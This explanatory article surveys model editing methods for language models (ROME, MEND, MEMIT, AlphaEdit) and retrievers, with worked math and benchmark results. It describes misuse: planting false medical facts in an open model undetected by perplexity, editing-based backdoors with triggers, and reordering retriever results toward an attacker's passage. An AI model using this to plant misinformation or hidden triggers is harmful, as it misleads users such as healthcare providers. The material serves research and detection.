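# Editing a model's associations with a few gradient steps: methods, misuse, detection and reversal

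## What an association is, and what counts as editing one

Model editing, or knowledge editing, means changing a trained neural network's response to a chosen input by altering a small part of the network, while leaving its other responses unchanged. Retraining a large model to fix one wrong answer costs far too much, so researchers developed model editing mainly to correct outdated facts in language models, though the same techniques can also introduce false ones.

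Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, edited what GPT-J, an openly available language model, returned about nitroprusside, a drug that lowers blood pressure. The edited model confidently described nitroprusside as a treatment for high blood sugar in several differently worded contexts. They consider an attacker who downloads an open model, alters it and uploads it again to a public repository, where a healthcare provider may pick it up. Across 1,025 false biomedical facts, they changed about 1.1% of the model's weights, and its perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text, stayed the same. Perplexity averages over a great deal of text, so a few changed answers would hardly affect it, and a provider who relied on a general quality check of that kind would have found nothing wrong.

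An association is a learned link by which one input leads the model to a particular output, such as the link from "nitroprusside" to "lowers blood pressure". Other examples are the links from a person to their employer and from a product to its safety record.

### Where a model keeps an association

A language model takes a piece of text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its weights are the numbers set by training, usually billions of them, arranged in tables called matrices. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers called the token's embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to each vector, and a feed-forward block adds an output computed from that vector alone. The model computes the next-token probabilities from the last token's vector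 after the final layer.

During training, the loss measures how wrong a model's prediction is. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. If a model gives "Port Louis" a 20% chance after "The capital of Mauritius is", the loss is about 1.6; at 90% it is about 0.1. The gradient of the loss has one number per weight, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A gradient step moves every weight slightly in the opposite direction, so that the loss falls. Training consists of a huge number of these steps over a huge amount of text. The crudest way to edit a model is to take a few more steps on a single example.

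Feed-forward blocks hold about two-thirds of the weights in a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Each block has two matrices, K and V, with a simple function f between them, and turns an input vector x into f(x·Kᵀ)·V. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) proposed reading the block as a memory in which each row of K is a key that responds to some pattern in the text so far, and the matching row of V is a value that raises the probability of certain next tokens. The block's output is the sum of the values, each weighted by how strongly its key responded.

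They tested the idea on a 16-layer model with 4,096 such pairs in every layer. For 160 randomly chosen keys, they collected the 25 text openings that activated each one most strongly and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. A key in layer 13 responded to text ending in a range of times, and one in layer 16 responded to television shows. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked token matched the actual next word of its key's top example only about 3.5% of the time, though this is far above chance (0.0004%). A typical input also activates hundreds of pairs in a layer at once, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual value. "Store" is therefore a fair description, provided it isn't taken to mean that each fact has its own separate place.

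Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, also described the layer in terms of keys and values but defined the two terms differently. Their key is the whole vector that enters the second matrix when the model reaches the last token of a subject's name, and their value is the whole vector that the matrix returns for it. (These are unrelated to the "keys" and "values" in attention.) This definition is more convenient for editing, and Han and colleagues relied on it too. To change what a model returns for one subject, an editor looks for a slightly different matrix that maps that subject's key to a new value and treats all other keys nearly as before.

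### Triples and passages

Researchers who study model editing usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, is in, Paris). A prompt supplies the subject and relation, and the model supplies the object. A triple can be read from either end, but the model's associations run in one direction. Meng and colleagues point out that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

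Some associations don't involve a triple, such as a retriever's association between a question and a passage. A retriever is a model that turns queries and passages into vectors and returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the query's. In retrieval-augmented generation, which many chat systems use, a retriever passes the passages it finds to a language model. Editing a retriever's association changes which passage ranks first, as *Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems* (2026) demonstrates on openly available retrievers.

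### Three aims and how to test them

An edit is a small, deliberate change to a trained model's weights, meant to alter chosen associations and leave the rest alone. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model trained in 2019, which might still assign a higher probability to Theresa May than to Boris Johnson as prime minister of the United Kingdom. An edit to correct this has three aims, each with its own test prompt.

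| Aim | Test prompt | The edit passes if the answer is | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit success | Who is the prime minister of the UK? | Boris Johnson | Reliability, efficacy |
| Generality | Who is the UK PM? | Boris Johnson | Generalization |
| Locality | What team does Messi play for? | the same as before the edit | Specificity |

The names vary between papers, and Mitchell and colleagues themselves use "edit success" for the average of the first two rows. The three aims have changed less, and both *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) and *ROSE* (2026) still score edits on them.

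Edit success and generality are each the share of prompts on which the edited model gives the new answer. Locality compares the edited model with the original. *ROSE* counts the unrelated prompts on which the two models agree. Mitchell and colleagues compare the models' full probability distributions over possible answers, which is stricter because it registers a drop in confidence from 90% to 60% even when the top answer stays the same. Neither measure depends on whether the answers are true, so if the original model had Messi's team wrong, a perfectly local edit keeps the mistake.

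It is easy to meet one aim at the expense of another. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on false facts, one at a time, the new answer became more likely than the old one every time, but it also displaced the correct answer on nearly 90% of prompts about neighbouring subjects. They also taught GPT-2 XL that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, and two of the methods they compared made the model describe the physicist Robert Millikan as a medical scientist too. A question about an unrelated subject, such as Messi, would have missed this error. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) therefore tests locality separately on other facts about the same subject and on unrelated abilities such as arithmetic.

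Generality is the shakiest of the three aims. It covers paraphrases, which are the easier part, and whatever follows from the new fact, where the right answer is often unclear. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) ask what should happen to a model that has just been taught that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, Canadian or something else, and the edit gives no way to choose. This is one of 12 open problems they list, and several of the others are no easier. They also observe that in practice editing changes one output for one prompt, in the hope that the wider consequences will follow. That is a good reason to treat the three aims as targets an edit can miss, and to count a change that fails on paraphrases as a poor edit rather than no edit at all.

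### Cases at the edge

An edit has to change the model's weights, and whoever makes it has to be trying to keep the change narrow. These two requirements are enough to classify most cases.

A system prompt is a standing instruction that a company places ahead of every conversation with its chatbot. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed a line in its system prompt telling it to ignore all sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had acted without approval, and that the company removed the line. When Euronews (2025) checked afterwards, Grok was naming Musk as the biggest spreader of disinformation on X. The line changed Grok's answers without changing its weights,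 and deleting it restored the old behaviour, so it was not an edit, although from the outside it resembled one because it distorted one topic and left the rest apparently normal. Users could catch it only because xAI had left its prompts open to read. After a second unauthorised prompt change that May, the company said it would publish the prompts on GitHub, according to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*.

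In-context editing puts the new fact into the prompt ahead of the user's question, along with worked examples that show the model how to apply it. Researchers class this as knowledge editing, but it falls outside the definition because it leaves the weights unchanged. The added text is readable, but Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024) note in *How to Make LLMs Forget* that a service can add it behind its interface, where the user sees only the question and the answer. A few systems are harder to classify. WISE, for instance, keeps new facts in a side memory made of extra weights and consults it when a query seems to call for it. It could be classified either way, though its memory holds numbers that nobody can read as sentences.

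Document poisoning changes what a system finds by putting false text in public, where anyone can find it, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. A BBC technology journalist published an article on his own website that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs and put himself first, citing an invented contest in South Dakota. Within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were repeating it, as he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Nobody retrains systems of that size in a day over one obscure page, so the claim almost certainly reached them through web search. Editing a retriever instead changes how documents are ranked and leaves the documents themselves unchanged.

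Full fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights and, according to Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) in *Position*, needs thousands of examples or more. ROME, the editing method that Meng and colleagues introduced, needs one example and changes at most 1% of the weights; MEND, from Mitchell and colleagues, also needs one and changes at most 4%. Purpose is a more telling difference. Someone who fine-tunes a model on thousands of legal documents wants a different model at the end, so this is not an edit. But fine-tuning can also be used to make edits. Hewitt, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing with Canonical Examples*, used LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, to make narrow corrections under a strict limit on other changes, and it did better than MEMIT, a dedicated editing method. In both cases, a person who downloads the model gets only the weights and no readable text. The training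 examples are presumably on the computer of whoever ran the training.

Machine unlearning aims to make a model lose information. In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare this with editing. Editing requires the model to give a particular new answer to the chosen questions, while unlearning requires only that it not give the old one. Both require the model to behave as it originally did everywhere else. They regard unlearning as a special case of editing if the new answer is a refusal, such as "I don't know".

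Unlearning can be treated as editing when the goal is only to change behaviour. A stronger goal is a model like the one that training would have produced without the data, and it seems doubtful that editing achieves this. Hossain and Kagal (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, cite earlier work in which facts deleted with ROME and MEMIT remained accessible in the model's internal vectors and through rephrased questions. A small weight change that produces a refusal is an edit, but whether it is also unlearning depends on what information remains in the model, which can't be determined from the refusal alone.

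A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Youssef and colleagues give the example of a bank that uses a model to judge loan applications, where an attacker is approved whenever the application contains certain words. "Backdoor" describes a behaviour and "edit" a way of changing a model, so one change can be both. They cite a framework that plants backdoors by editing, with as few as 15 poisoned examples and in about two minutes. A backdoor that comes from poisoned data in ordinary large-scale training is not an edit. The nitroprusside edit is not a backdoor, because anyone who asks about the drug gets the false answer. An inspector won't find either kind of change written as a sentence in the model's files, but can discover an edit like the nitroprusside one by asking the right question, whereas a backdoor stays hidden until someone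 hits on the trigger.

### What people want it for

The original motive for editing was to correct outdated facts, such as who heads a government. Hewitt and colleagues tested edits on company chief executives, who change often, and on country capitals that models get wrong. They counted a correction as successful if the edited model put at least 20% of its probability on the right capital, or 5% on the right executive, in a natural paragraph that called for the name. At their strictest setting, the model's average loss on general text could rise by no more than one part in 100,000. Gains under limits of this kind were small. In one comparison, their best method raised success rates by 4.8%, compared with 0.3% for the runner-up.

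The same study also tested editing as a way to reduce bias. For a stereotype such as "researchers are coldhearted", the goal was to push the probability of the offending word below 0.1%. For the opening "The nurse said", the loss was the gap between the log-probabilities of "she" and "he", which is zero when the two are equally likely. The same procedure would add bias just as easily if given different examples. Meng and colleagues warned in their paper that direct editing could be used to insert bias or malicious misinformation.

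One use of editing, removing private data, has a legal basis. Li and colleagues point to European and Californian privacy rules that let people ask for their personal data to be deleted. The results so far are mixed. Hossain and Kagal tried to make a model forget a set of invented authors. When they used ROME to make "dummy" the new answer to every question, the edited model passed their statistical test for forgetting but scored only 0.153 on what it was supposed to keep, against 0.614 for a comparison model never trained on the material to be forgotten. ROME's designers built it to change one fact at a time, so the low score is not very surprising. Li and colleagues got better results with AlphaEdit, a later method meant for long runs of edits. On 40 real-world facts in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the overlap between the model's answers and the true ones was 0.08 for the facts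 to be forgotten and 0.69 for those to be kept.

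## How a few gradient steps rewrite a fact in a language model

An edit to a language model adds a small matrix, dW, to one or more of the model's weight matrices. There are three main ways to choose dW. Fine-tuning takes it more or less directly from the gradient. A meta-learned editor first passes the gradient through a second network. Locate-then-edit methods use gradient descent only to find what a layer should return for the subject, then calculate dW with a formula. These methods have a lot in common because the gradient of a single example has a very simple form.

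### The gradient of one example

A matrix W maps a key k to the value v = Wk. Increasing the weight in row i and column j changes only entry i of the value, in proportion to entry j of the key. The gradient for that weight is therefore entry i of δ times entry j of k, where δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the value. The gradient for the whole matrix is δkᵀ, a column vector times a row vector, which is a rank-one matrix. This is the gradient for one token, and a longer text gives a sum of such matrices, one per token, as Mitchell and colleagues point out.

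A two-dimensional example shows the side effects. Let W be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and let k = (1, 1), so the old value is also (1, 1). Suppose the new fact needs the value (1, 3). The new value minus the old one is r = (0, 2). If the loss is half the squared distance between the value and (1, 3), then δ = −r, and one gradient step with a step size of one half gives a dW with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

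The edited matrix returns (1, 3) for k, as intended. But for the key (1, 0), which could belong to a different subject, it now returns (1, 1) instead of (1, 0). The output for every key x shifts in proportion to the dot product kᵀx, so only keys whose dot product with k is zero, such as (1, −1), keep their original output.

### Fine-tuning on a single fact

A real model usually needs several steps. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL and GPT-J as a comparison for ROME, they changed one feed-forward matrix and stopped once the loss fell to 0.03, when the model gave the new answer a probability of about 97%. They tested the result on CounterFact, their own set of 21,919 false statements. An edit succeeds if the new answer is now more likely than the old one. The same comparison on paraphrases measures generality. Locality is measured on prompts about neighbouring subjects for which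 the old answer is correct. It is the share of these prompts on which the old answer is still more likely than the new one.

Fine-tuning overfits because the loss depends on a single prompt, so training can lower it by making "Scotland" likely after almost anything, not just after "Liberty Island is in". After fine-tuning on that false claim, GPT-J recommended getting to the island through the "Scotland Scotland Ferry website".

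The obvious remedy is to limit how far the weights can move. In the version that Meng and colleagues tested, each weight of GPT-J had to stay within 0.00005 of its original value. This protected the neighbours but cost about half of the generality:

| Single edits to GPT-J on CounterFact (2022) | Edit success | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
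| Fine-tuning with a limit | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| MEND | 97.4% | 53.6% | 53.9% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

A limit of this kind treats all weights alike, whichever keys they affect, so it is an imprecise way to protect particular associations. Mitchell and colleagues instead penalized changes in the model's predictions on other text. When they fine-tuned GPT-J, the penalty lowered the edit success rate from 80% to 36% and only slightly reduced the increase in perplexity, from 0.125 to 0.109. On the smaller GPT-Neo, it removed most of the damage but also lowered the success rate.

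Plain fine-tuning does badly in more recent tests, which use newer models and long sequences of edits. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres*, put 5,000 facts into Llama 3 8B, 100 at a time. The fine-tuned model and the model edited with ROME both collapsed almost immediately.

It is less clear how much of this is due to fine-tuning itself. Each new round minimises the loss on the new batch, and that loss has no term to preserve the facts from earlier rounds. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-J on 10,000 true facts at once. The model then answered 70% of the edit prompts correctly, compared with about 20% for MEND and for ROME. With 10,000 false facts, the success rate was 99%, but the model could no longer write fluent text.

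Hewitt and colleagues found that LoRA beat MEMIT under a strict cap on overall damage to the model, and that a large search over training settings was crucial for every method they tried. The evidence against naive fine-tuning repeated batch after batch is strong, but it is much weaker against a light, carefully tuned version that makes all the edits together.

### Training a network to correct the gradient

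Fine-tuning applies the gradient unchanged. A meta-learned editor is a second network that turns the gradient into a better update. Such an editor is hard to build because the gradient is so large. For a square weight matrix with 10,000 rows, it has 100 million entries. Even a linear editor that mapped all of these entries to a rank-one update would need about 2 trillion weights.

MEND avoids this problem by using the gradient's rank-one form. The gradient for one token is δkᵀ, so the vectors δ and k contain all of its information in only 20,000 entries. MEND's network takes these two vectors and returns two new ones of the same sizes. The change to the matrix is the product of the new vectors, multiplied by a step size that is also learned in training. The network initially returns its inputs unchanged, so an untrained editor makes an ordinary gradient step. When Mitchell and colleagues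 started from random weights instead, edit success on a small GPT-2 model fell from 0.86 to 0.27.

Each round of training goes as follows:

1. Draw an example edit, a paraphrase of it and an unrelated input.
2. Compute the gradient for the edit, pass it through the editor and apply the resulting update.
3. Measure how unlikely the edited model still finds the new answer to the paraphrase.
4. Measure how far the edited model's output probabilities for the unrelated input have moved from the original model's.
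5. Adjust the editor's weights to reduce a weighted sum of the two measurements. The language model's own weights go back to what they were.

MEND is therefore trained for both generality and locality. Plain fine-tuning optimizes neither directly, and adding a penalty for changed predictions covers only locality. For GPT-style models, Mitchell and colleagues built about 68,000 example edits, each pairing a Wikipedia passage with a ten-token continuation from a small language model. Training took less than a day on one GPU, even for models with more than 10 billion weights. On GPT-J, MEND succeeded on 88% of edits and raised perplexity by 0.031, while fine-tuning succeeded on 80% and raised it by 0.125.

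Those figures come from 2021. CounterFact was a harder test, and MEND's weak point there was neighbouring subjects. When Meng and colleagues trained a version of MEND for GPT-2 XL on CounterFact's own examples, generality rose from 65% to 97%, but locality fell from 38% to under 6%. The likely reason is that the unrelated inputs in step 1 are random, so an editor can do well in training even if it applies an edit about Pierre Curie to people who resemble him.

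MEND also becomes less reliable when editing many facts at once, because it computes a separate update for each fact and adds them up. If two subjects have overlapping keys, each one's update also shifts the other's value, and both values end up wrong. On a small question-answering model, edit success fell from 98% for one edit to 67% for 125 simultaneous edits.

Tan, Zhang and Fu (2023), in *Massive Editing for Large Language Model via Meta Learning*, kept MEND's network and replaced the addition. Their method, MALMEN, first works out how far each separate update would have shifted the value for its own key. It then looks for one matrix S that produces all of those shifts as nearly as possible. If the columns of U are the keys and the columns of D are the desired shifts, the answer is a standard least-squares formula:

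S = DUᵀ(UUᵀ + λI)⁻¹

Here λ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. With 512 facts in a small GPT-2 model, least squares gave 99.7% edit success, compared with 52% for adding up the updates. With 8,192 facts in GPT-J, MALMEN reached 99.7% edit success and 93% generality.

A meta-learned editor must be trained before it can make edits. MALMEN's editor trained on a set of 244,173 questions. Such an editor also fits only the model it was trained for, in its current state. Tan and colleagues note that earlier editors of this type need retraining after a few updates, so they aimed for one large batch of edits instead of a long sequence.

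### ROME: find the value, then write it

Locate-then-edit methods need no second network. ROME, the original one, has four steps, and gradient descent appears in only one of them.

Meng and colleagues chose which layer to edit using a procedure they call causal tracing. They ran the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded all its internal vectors. They ran it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which usually spoils the answer. To find out which vectors bring the answer back, they repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring one vector to its clean state. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Feed-forward blocks in the middle layers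 contributed most of the effect, so Meng and colleagues chose to edit the second matrix of the feed-forward block in layer 18.

ROME computes the key by feeding the model the subject's name after various short random openings and averaging the vectors that enter the chosen matrix at the name's last token. Leaving out the random openings lowered ROME's overall score from 89.2 to 86.1.

Finding the new value takes at most 20 steps of gradient descent, which change a vector rather than the model's weights. The steps start from the matrix's ordinary output for the subject and adjust it until the model gives the new answer. A second term in the loss penalises changes in how the model completes "Liberty Island is a", so that the model still describes it as an island. In one test, a model fine-tuned with a limit on weight changes instead described Liberty Island as a university campus.

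**Write it into the matrix.** With r again standing for the new value minus the old one, the update is:

dW = r kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The matrix C summarises the keys to protect. It is the sum of xxᵀ over a large sample of keys x. Meng and colleagues used 100,000 keys from Wikipedia text. The denominator is a single number that scales the update so that k gets exactly its new value. Among all the updates that achieve this, the formula gives the one with the smallest total squared change across the sampled keys.

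The result is a rank-one update, like a gradient step. If C is the identity matrix, dW in the two-dimensional example again has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). The improvement in locality comes from replacing kᵀ with kᵀC⁻¹.

### What it costs to protect a key

Suppose the sample contains the key (1, 0) nine times and the key (0, 1) once. C is then a diagonal matrix with entries 9 and 1, and the second row of dW changes from (1, 1) to (0.2, 1.8). The output for the target key k = (1, 1) still moves by 2, as the edit requires. The output for the common key (1, 0) moves by 0.2 instead of 1, while the output for the rare key (0, 1) moves by 1.8.

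The formula reduces the total squared change over the ten sampled keys from 10 to 3.6, but it doesn't eliminate the side effects. Since (1, 0) and (0, 1) add up to k, their shifts must always add up to 2, and C only determines how the 2 is divided between them. The edit gives common keys a smaller shift and rare keys a larger one.

A key very close to k is affected even more. The key (0.9, 1.1) shifts by 2.16, slightly more than the target itself. Giving this key enormous weight in C could keep it from shifting, but the second row of dW would then have to be close to (11, −9), which would shift (1, 0) by 11 and (0, 1) by −9.

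Real layers have thousands of dimensions, so two randomly chosen keys overlap much less than they do here. But subjects that seldom occur in the Wikipedia sample, and subjects whose keys resemble the target's, are still weak spots. A test on ordinary text mostly uses common keys, for which the formula keeps the change small. This may partly explain why Han and colleagues learned so little from the perplexity of their edited medical model.

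ROME was clearly the best method of its time for single edits, as the scores for GPT-J show. Its edits also carried over to related text. A GPT-2 XL model edited to put Liberty Island in Scotland did more than repeat the edited sentence and placed the island near Loch Lomond, although this doesn't establish whether a model in any sense believes the new fact. Fifteen volunteers compared texts for 50 inserted facts and rated ROME's as more consistent with the new fact but somewhat less fluent than those from fine-tuning with a limit.

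### From one fact to thousands

ROME does not scale to many repeated edits. When Meng and colleagues tested it on GPT-J, it held up for 10 edits and began to deteriorate at 32. After 10,000 edits, its edit success, generality and locality on CounterFact were all about 50%. Every CounterFact test compares just two answers, so random guessing would score the same, and these results mean that the model had stopped working.

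Their own method, MEMIT, writes a whole batch in one calculation. Let the columns of K be the keys of the new facts and the columns of R the differences between their new and old values. The update is:

dW = RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

ROME forces the matrix to return the new value exactly. MEMIT minimises a combined error over the new facts and the sampled keys, so the matrix may return each new value only approximately. A multiplier on C controls how much the old keys count. ROME's edits generalise slightly better when there are only a few, and Meng and colleagues think MEMIT's softer requirement is the reason.

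MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). It first uses gradient descent to find the vector that each subject should have after layer 8. It then updates layer 3 to supply a sixth of the change needed to reach that vector, recomputes the activations, updates layer 4 to supply a fifth of what remains, and so on up to layer 8. After MEMIT inserted 10,000 false facts into GPT-J, edit success was 98.9%, generality 88.6% and locality 73.7%. On GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights, the scores were a few points lower. Some relations were harder to edit than others, and all the editing methods had trouble changing the sport an athlete plays.

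AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues introduced in *AlphaEdit* (2024), goes further in protecting old keys. C in ROME and MEMIT makes it expensive to disturb a common key, whereas AlphaEdit forbids it. The method looks for directions that the sampled keys don't use, and builds a projection matrix P that keeps those directions and removes all others. Any protected key x then satisfies Px = 0, so an update of the form dW·P leaves its value exactly as it was. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, whose main subject is what such updates give away about the edited facts, write it as:

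dW = RKᵀP(KKᵀP + I)⁻¹

The full version for long sequences has one more term, which protects the keys of earlier edits.

The table shows how the methods differ on the two-dimensional example. It gives only the second row of dW, since the first is always (0, 0), and the shift that row causes for each key. For AlphaEdit, the table omits the final I, which only keeps updates small.

| Method | Second row of dW | Target (1, 1) | Key (1, 0) | Key (0, 1) |
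|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient step, or ROME with C the identity | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| ROME with C = diag(9, 1) | (0.2, 1.8) | 2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| MEMIT with C = diag(9, 1) | (0.11, 0.95) | 1.05 | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| AlphaEdit protecting (1, 0) only | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

MEMIT gets only about halfway to the target here, because ten old keys outweigh a single new one. AlphaEdit protects (1, 0) perfectly and moves (0, 1) by the full 2. If it had to protect both keys, no direction would be free, so P would be zero and no edit would be possible. In a real layer, the keys in a large, varied sample use nearly every direction at least slightly, so AlphaEdit treats a direction as free when their use of it falls below a cut-off close to zero. Its guarantee therefore depends on both the cut-off and the sample.

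### What current methods reach

In the best independent check of AlphaEdit, *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) ran the released code on Llama 3 8B and inserted 2,000 CounterFact facts in batches of 100. Edit success reached 99%, generality 93% and locality 69%, all close to the original claims. Locality for the unedited model was 89%, so the edits lowered it by 20 points. This drop is consistent with AlphaEdit's guarantee, which covers only the sampled keys, because CounterFact tests locality on subjects chosen to resemble the edited ones.

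When editing continued to 5,000 edits, all four models in this part of the study scored 48% or 49% for edit success, again about chance level. General abilities also declined. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of exam questions, fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1 by 10,000 edits. From roughly 5,000 edits onwards, the model also became worse at telling requests it should refuse from harmless ones.

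Two of Suresh and Hariharan's results call for more caution. GPT-J's edit success was 48% after 5,000 edits but 98% after 10,000, and they leave open whether the model recovered. A fault in the evaluation seems more likely, since it's hard to see how another 5,000 edits would repair a damaged matrix. They also found that the edited models wrote incoherent text after only 2,000 edits, when the probability-based scores still looked excellent. Changing how the code generates text mostly fixed the incoherence in the unedited models, but not in the edited ones. It is not yet known whether a bug remains or AlphaEdit does damage that comparing the probabilities of two answers can't detect.

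Results on other model families vary. After 2,000 edits, Qwen2.5 3B had 99.8% edit success and 80% locality. Gemma 2 2B reached only 45%. Suresh and Hariharan suspect the cause is an extra normalisation step after Gemma's feed-forward block, which rescales the block's output and so breaks the assumption that a change to the matrix carries through in proportion. Phi-3 also appeared to fail, but the evidence is poor because the model scored at chance level even before editing and rated Paris and Berlin about equally likely in a basic check. This suggests a problem with the test rather than with AlphaEdit.

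Newer methods mostly add further restrictions on the update. SPHERE, from Liu and colleagues, takes the update dW that another method produces and weakens the part along the main directions of the original weight matrix. In their run of 5,000 edits on Llama 3 8B, most older methods collapsed well before 3,000 edits, and AlphaEdit lasted longest among them. SPHERE outperformed AlphaEdit by an average of 16% across tests on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. So a few thousand facts is a realistic capacity for a model of this size, far more than an editor needs to change one fact or ten.

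Locality is the least reliable of these numbers. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested an unedited Llama 3 8B on 2,000 locality questions from zsRE, a set of factual questions that nearly every editing paper uses alongside CounterFact. The model's answers matched the official ones only about 33% of the time. On the other questions, the usual score can't register the loss of a fact, because the model never had it. The unedited model still got 38% of the answer tokens right on those questions, because the first part of a name often makes the rest easy to predict.

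In the reproduction of AlphaEdit, Qwen2.5 3B's locality score on zsRE rose from 37% before the edits to 46% after them. Editing can't preserve old answers better than leaving the model alone, so the score must be measuring something else, perhaps that the edits trained the model to answer in the test's format. Liu and colleagues recommend comparing the model's output probabilities before and after the edit, without reference to an official answer, much as Mitchell and colleagues did.

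### Data, time and share of weights

The published costs come from different hardware and different code, so only large differences mean much. All the times below are for GPT-J.

| Method | Preparation | Time for the edits | Matrices changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | None | 29 minutes for 10,000 facts | 1 |
| MEND | About 68,000 example edits, under a day of training | 98 seconds for 10,000 facts | 6 |
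| MALMEN | 244,173 training questions | 12.25 hours for 16,384 facts, training included | 6 |
| ROME | 100,000 keys from Wikipedia text | 12.29 hours for 10,000 facts | 1 |
| MEMIT | A similar sample of keys | 7.44 hours for 10,000 facts | 6 |

Each of these matrices holds about 1.1% of GPT-J's weights, so editing six of them changes nearly 7%. Youssef and colleagues give a ceiling of 4% for MEND. That figure fits GPT-2 XL, where each matrix holds a smaller share of the weights. AlphaEdit follows MEMIT's procedure up to the last formula and adds one matrix decomposition, which it can compute in advance.

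MEND made 10,000 edits in 98 seconds but left GPT-J practically unchanged, with 15.7% edit success against 15.2% for the original model. MEMIT took hours partly because its code searches for the new values one after another, although it could do so in parallel.

Every method edits a single fact quickly. ROME takes about two seconds on GPT-2 XL, and a trained MEND editor takes about a tenth of a second. ROME's sample of keys comes from public text and has to be collected only once per model, so ROME takes the least total effort for someone who wants one good edit to an open model.

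### Does the "locate" step locate anything?

The name "locate-then-edit" implies that an editor has to find where the model stores a fact before changing it. Meng and colleagues found some evidence for this when they tried ROME at many combinations of layer and token in GPT-2 XL. It worked best at the last token of the subject, with generality peaking at layer 18, and causal tracing had already identified the same region. They concluded that they understood both where and how the model stores factual associations.

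Hase, Bansal and colleagues disputed this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They found that where tracing locates a fact does not predict where editing works best. They also objected to the reasoning behind the usual check, in which researchers edit the suggested component and see whether the model's behaviour changes. A successful edit doesn't establish that edits work better where the tracing effect is stronger, that the edit had to be made in that component, or that no other place would have been better.

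The two findings can both be true. Averaged over many facts, tracing effects and editing success may both peak in the middle layers, even if the tracing result for a particular fact doesn't help predict the best layer for editing it. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well, which suggests that the exact location is rather arbitrary.

Results from the other families of methods support the sceptics. In GPT-J, MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8 because tracing located facts there. MALMEN edits the last six layers, and Tan and colleagues report that it outperformed MEMIT on up to 16,384 facts, with locality never more than 0.02 below the best method. The comparison is imperfect because MALMEN works on the tokens that produce the answer and MEMIT on the last token of the subject, but it shows that an edit can succeed far from where tracing finds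 the fact. ROME's formula doesn't depend on tracing either, since it needs a key, a new value and C, which exist at every layer.

In practice, people often skip causal tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements in GPT-2 XL, does no tracing and applies ROME at the default layer in EasyEdit, a model-editing library. The layer is then a setting chosen once per model, much like a learning rate. This doesn't affect the scores of ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which depend on the edited model's answers, but it makes a successful edit weaker evidence of where the fact was stored. Anyone inspecting a model for edits also has to consider every layer, because whoever made the edit could have chosen any of them.

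## Editing what a search model or a built-in memory table retrieves

Editing works on search models as well as on models that write text. A retriever ranks the passages in a collection and returns the top few, often five. An edit succeeds only if the chosen passage now ranks above the passages that used to outrank it. An editor can't simply raise the probability of a new answer, as in a text model, because a retriever outputs a ranking rather than a next word.

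### How an edit reorders passages

Retrievers commonly compare the query's vector with each passage's vector by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For vectors of length 1, it equals their dot product.

Suppose a query has the vector (1, 0), an ordinary passage has (0.9, 0.436) and a passage that an attacker favours has (0.6, 0.8). The ordinary passage scores 0.90 and the favoured one 0.60. An edit to the retriever then turns the query's vector towards the favoured passage:

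| Query vector | Turn | Ordinary passage | Favoured passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | None | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| (0.980, 0.199) | 11° | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| (0.707, 0.707) | 45° | 0.94 | 0.99 |

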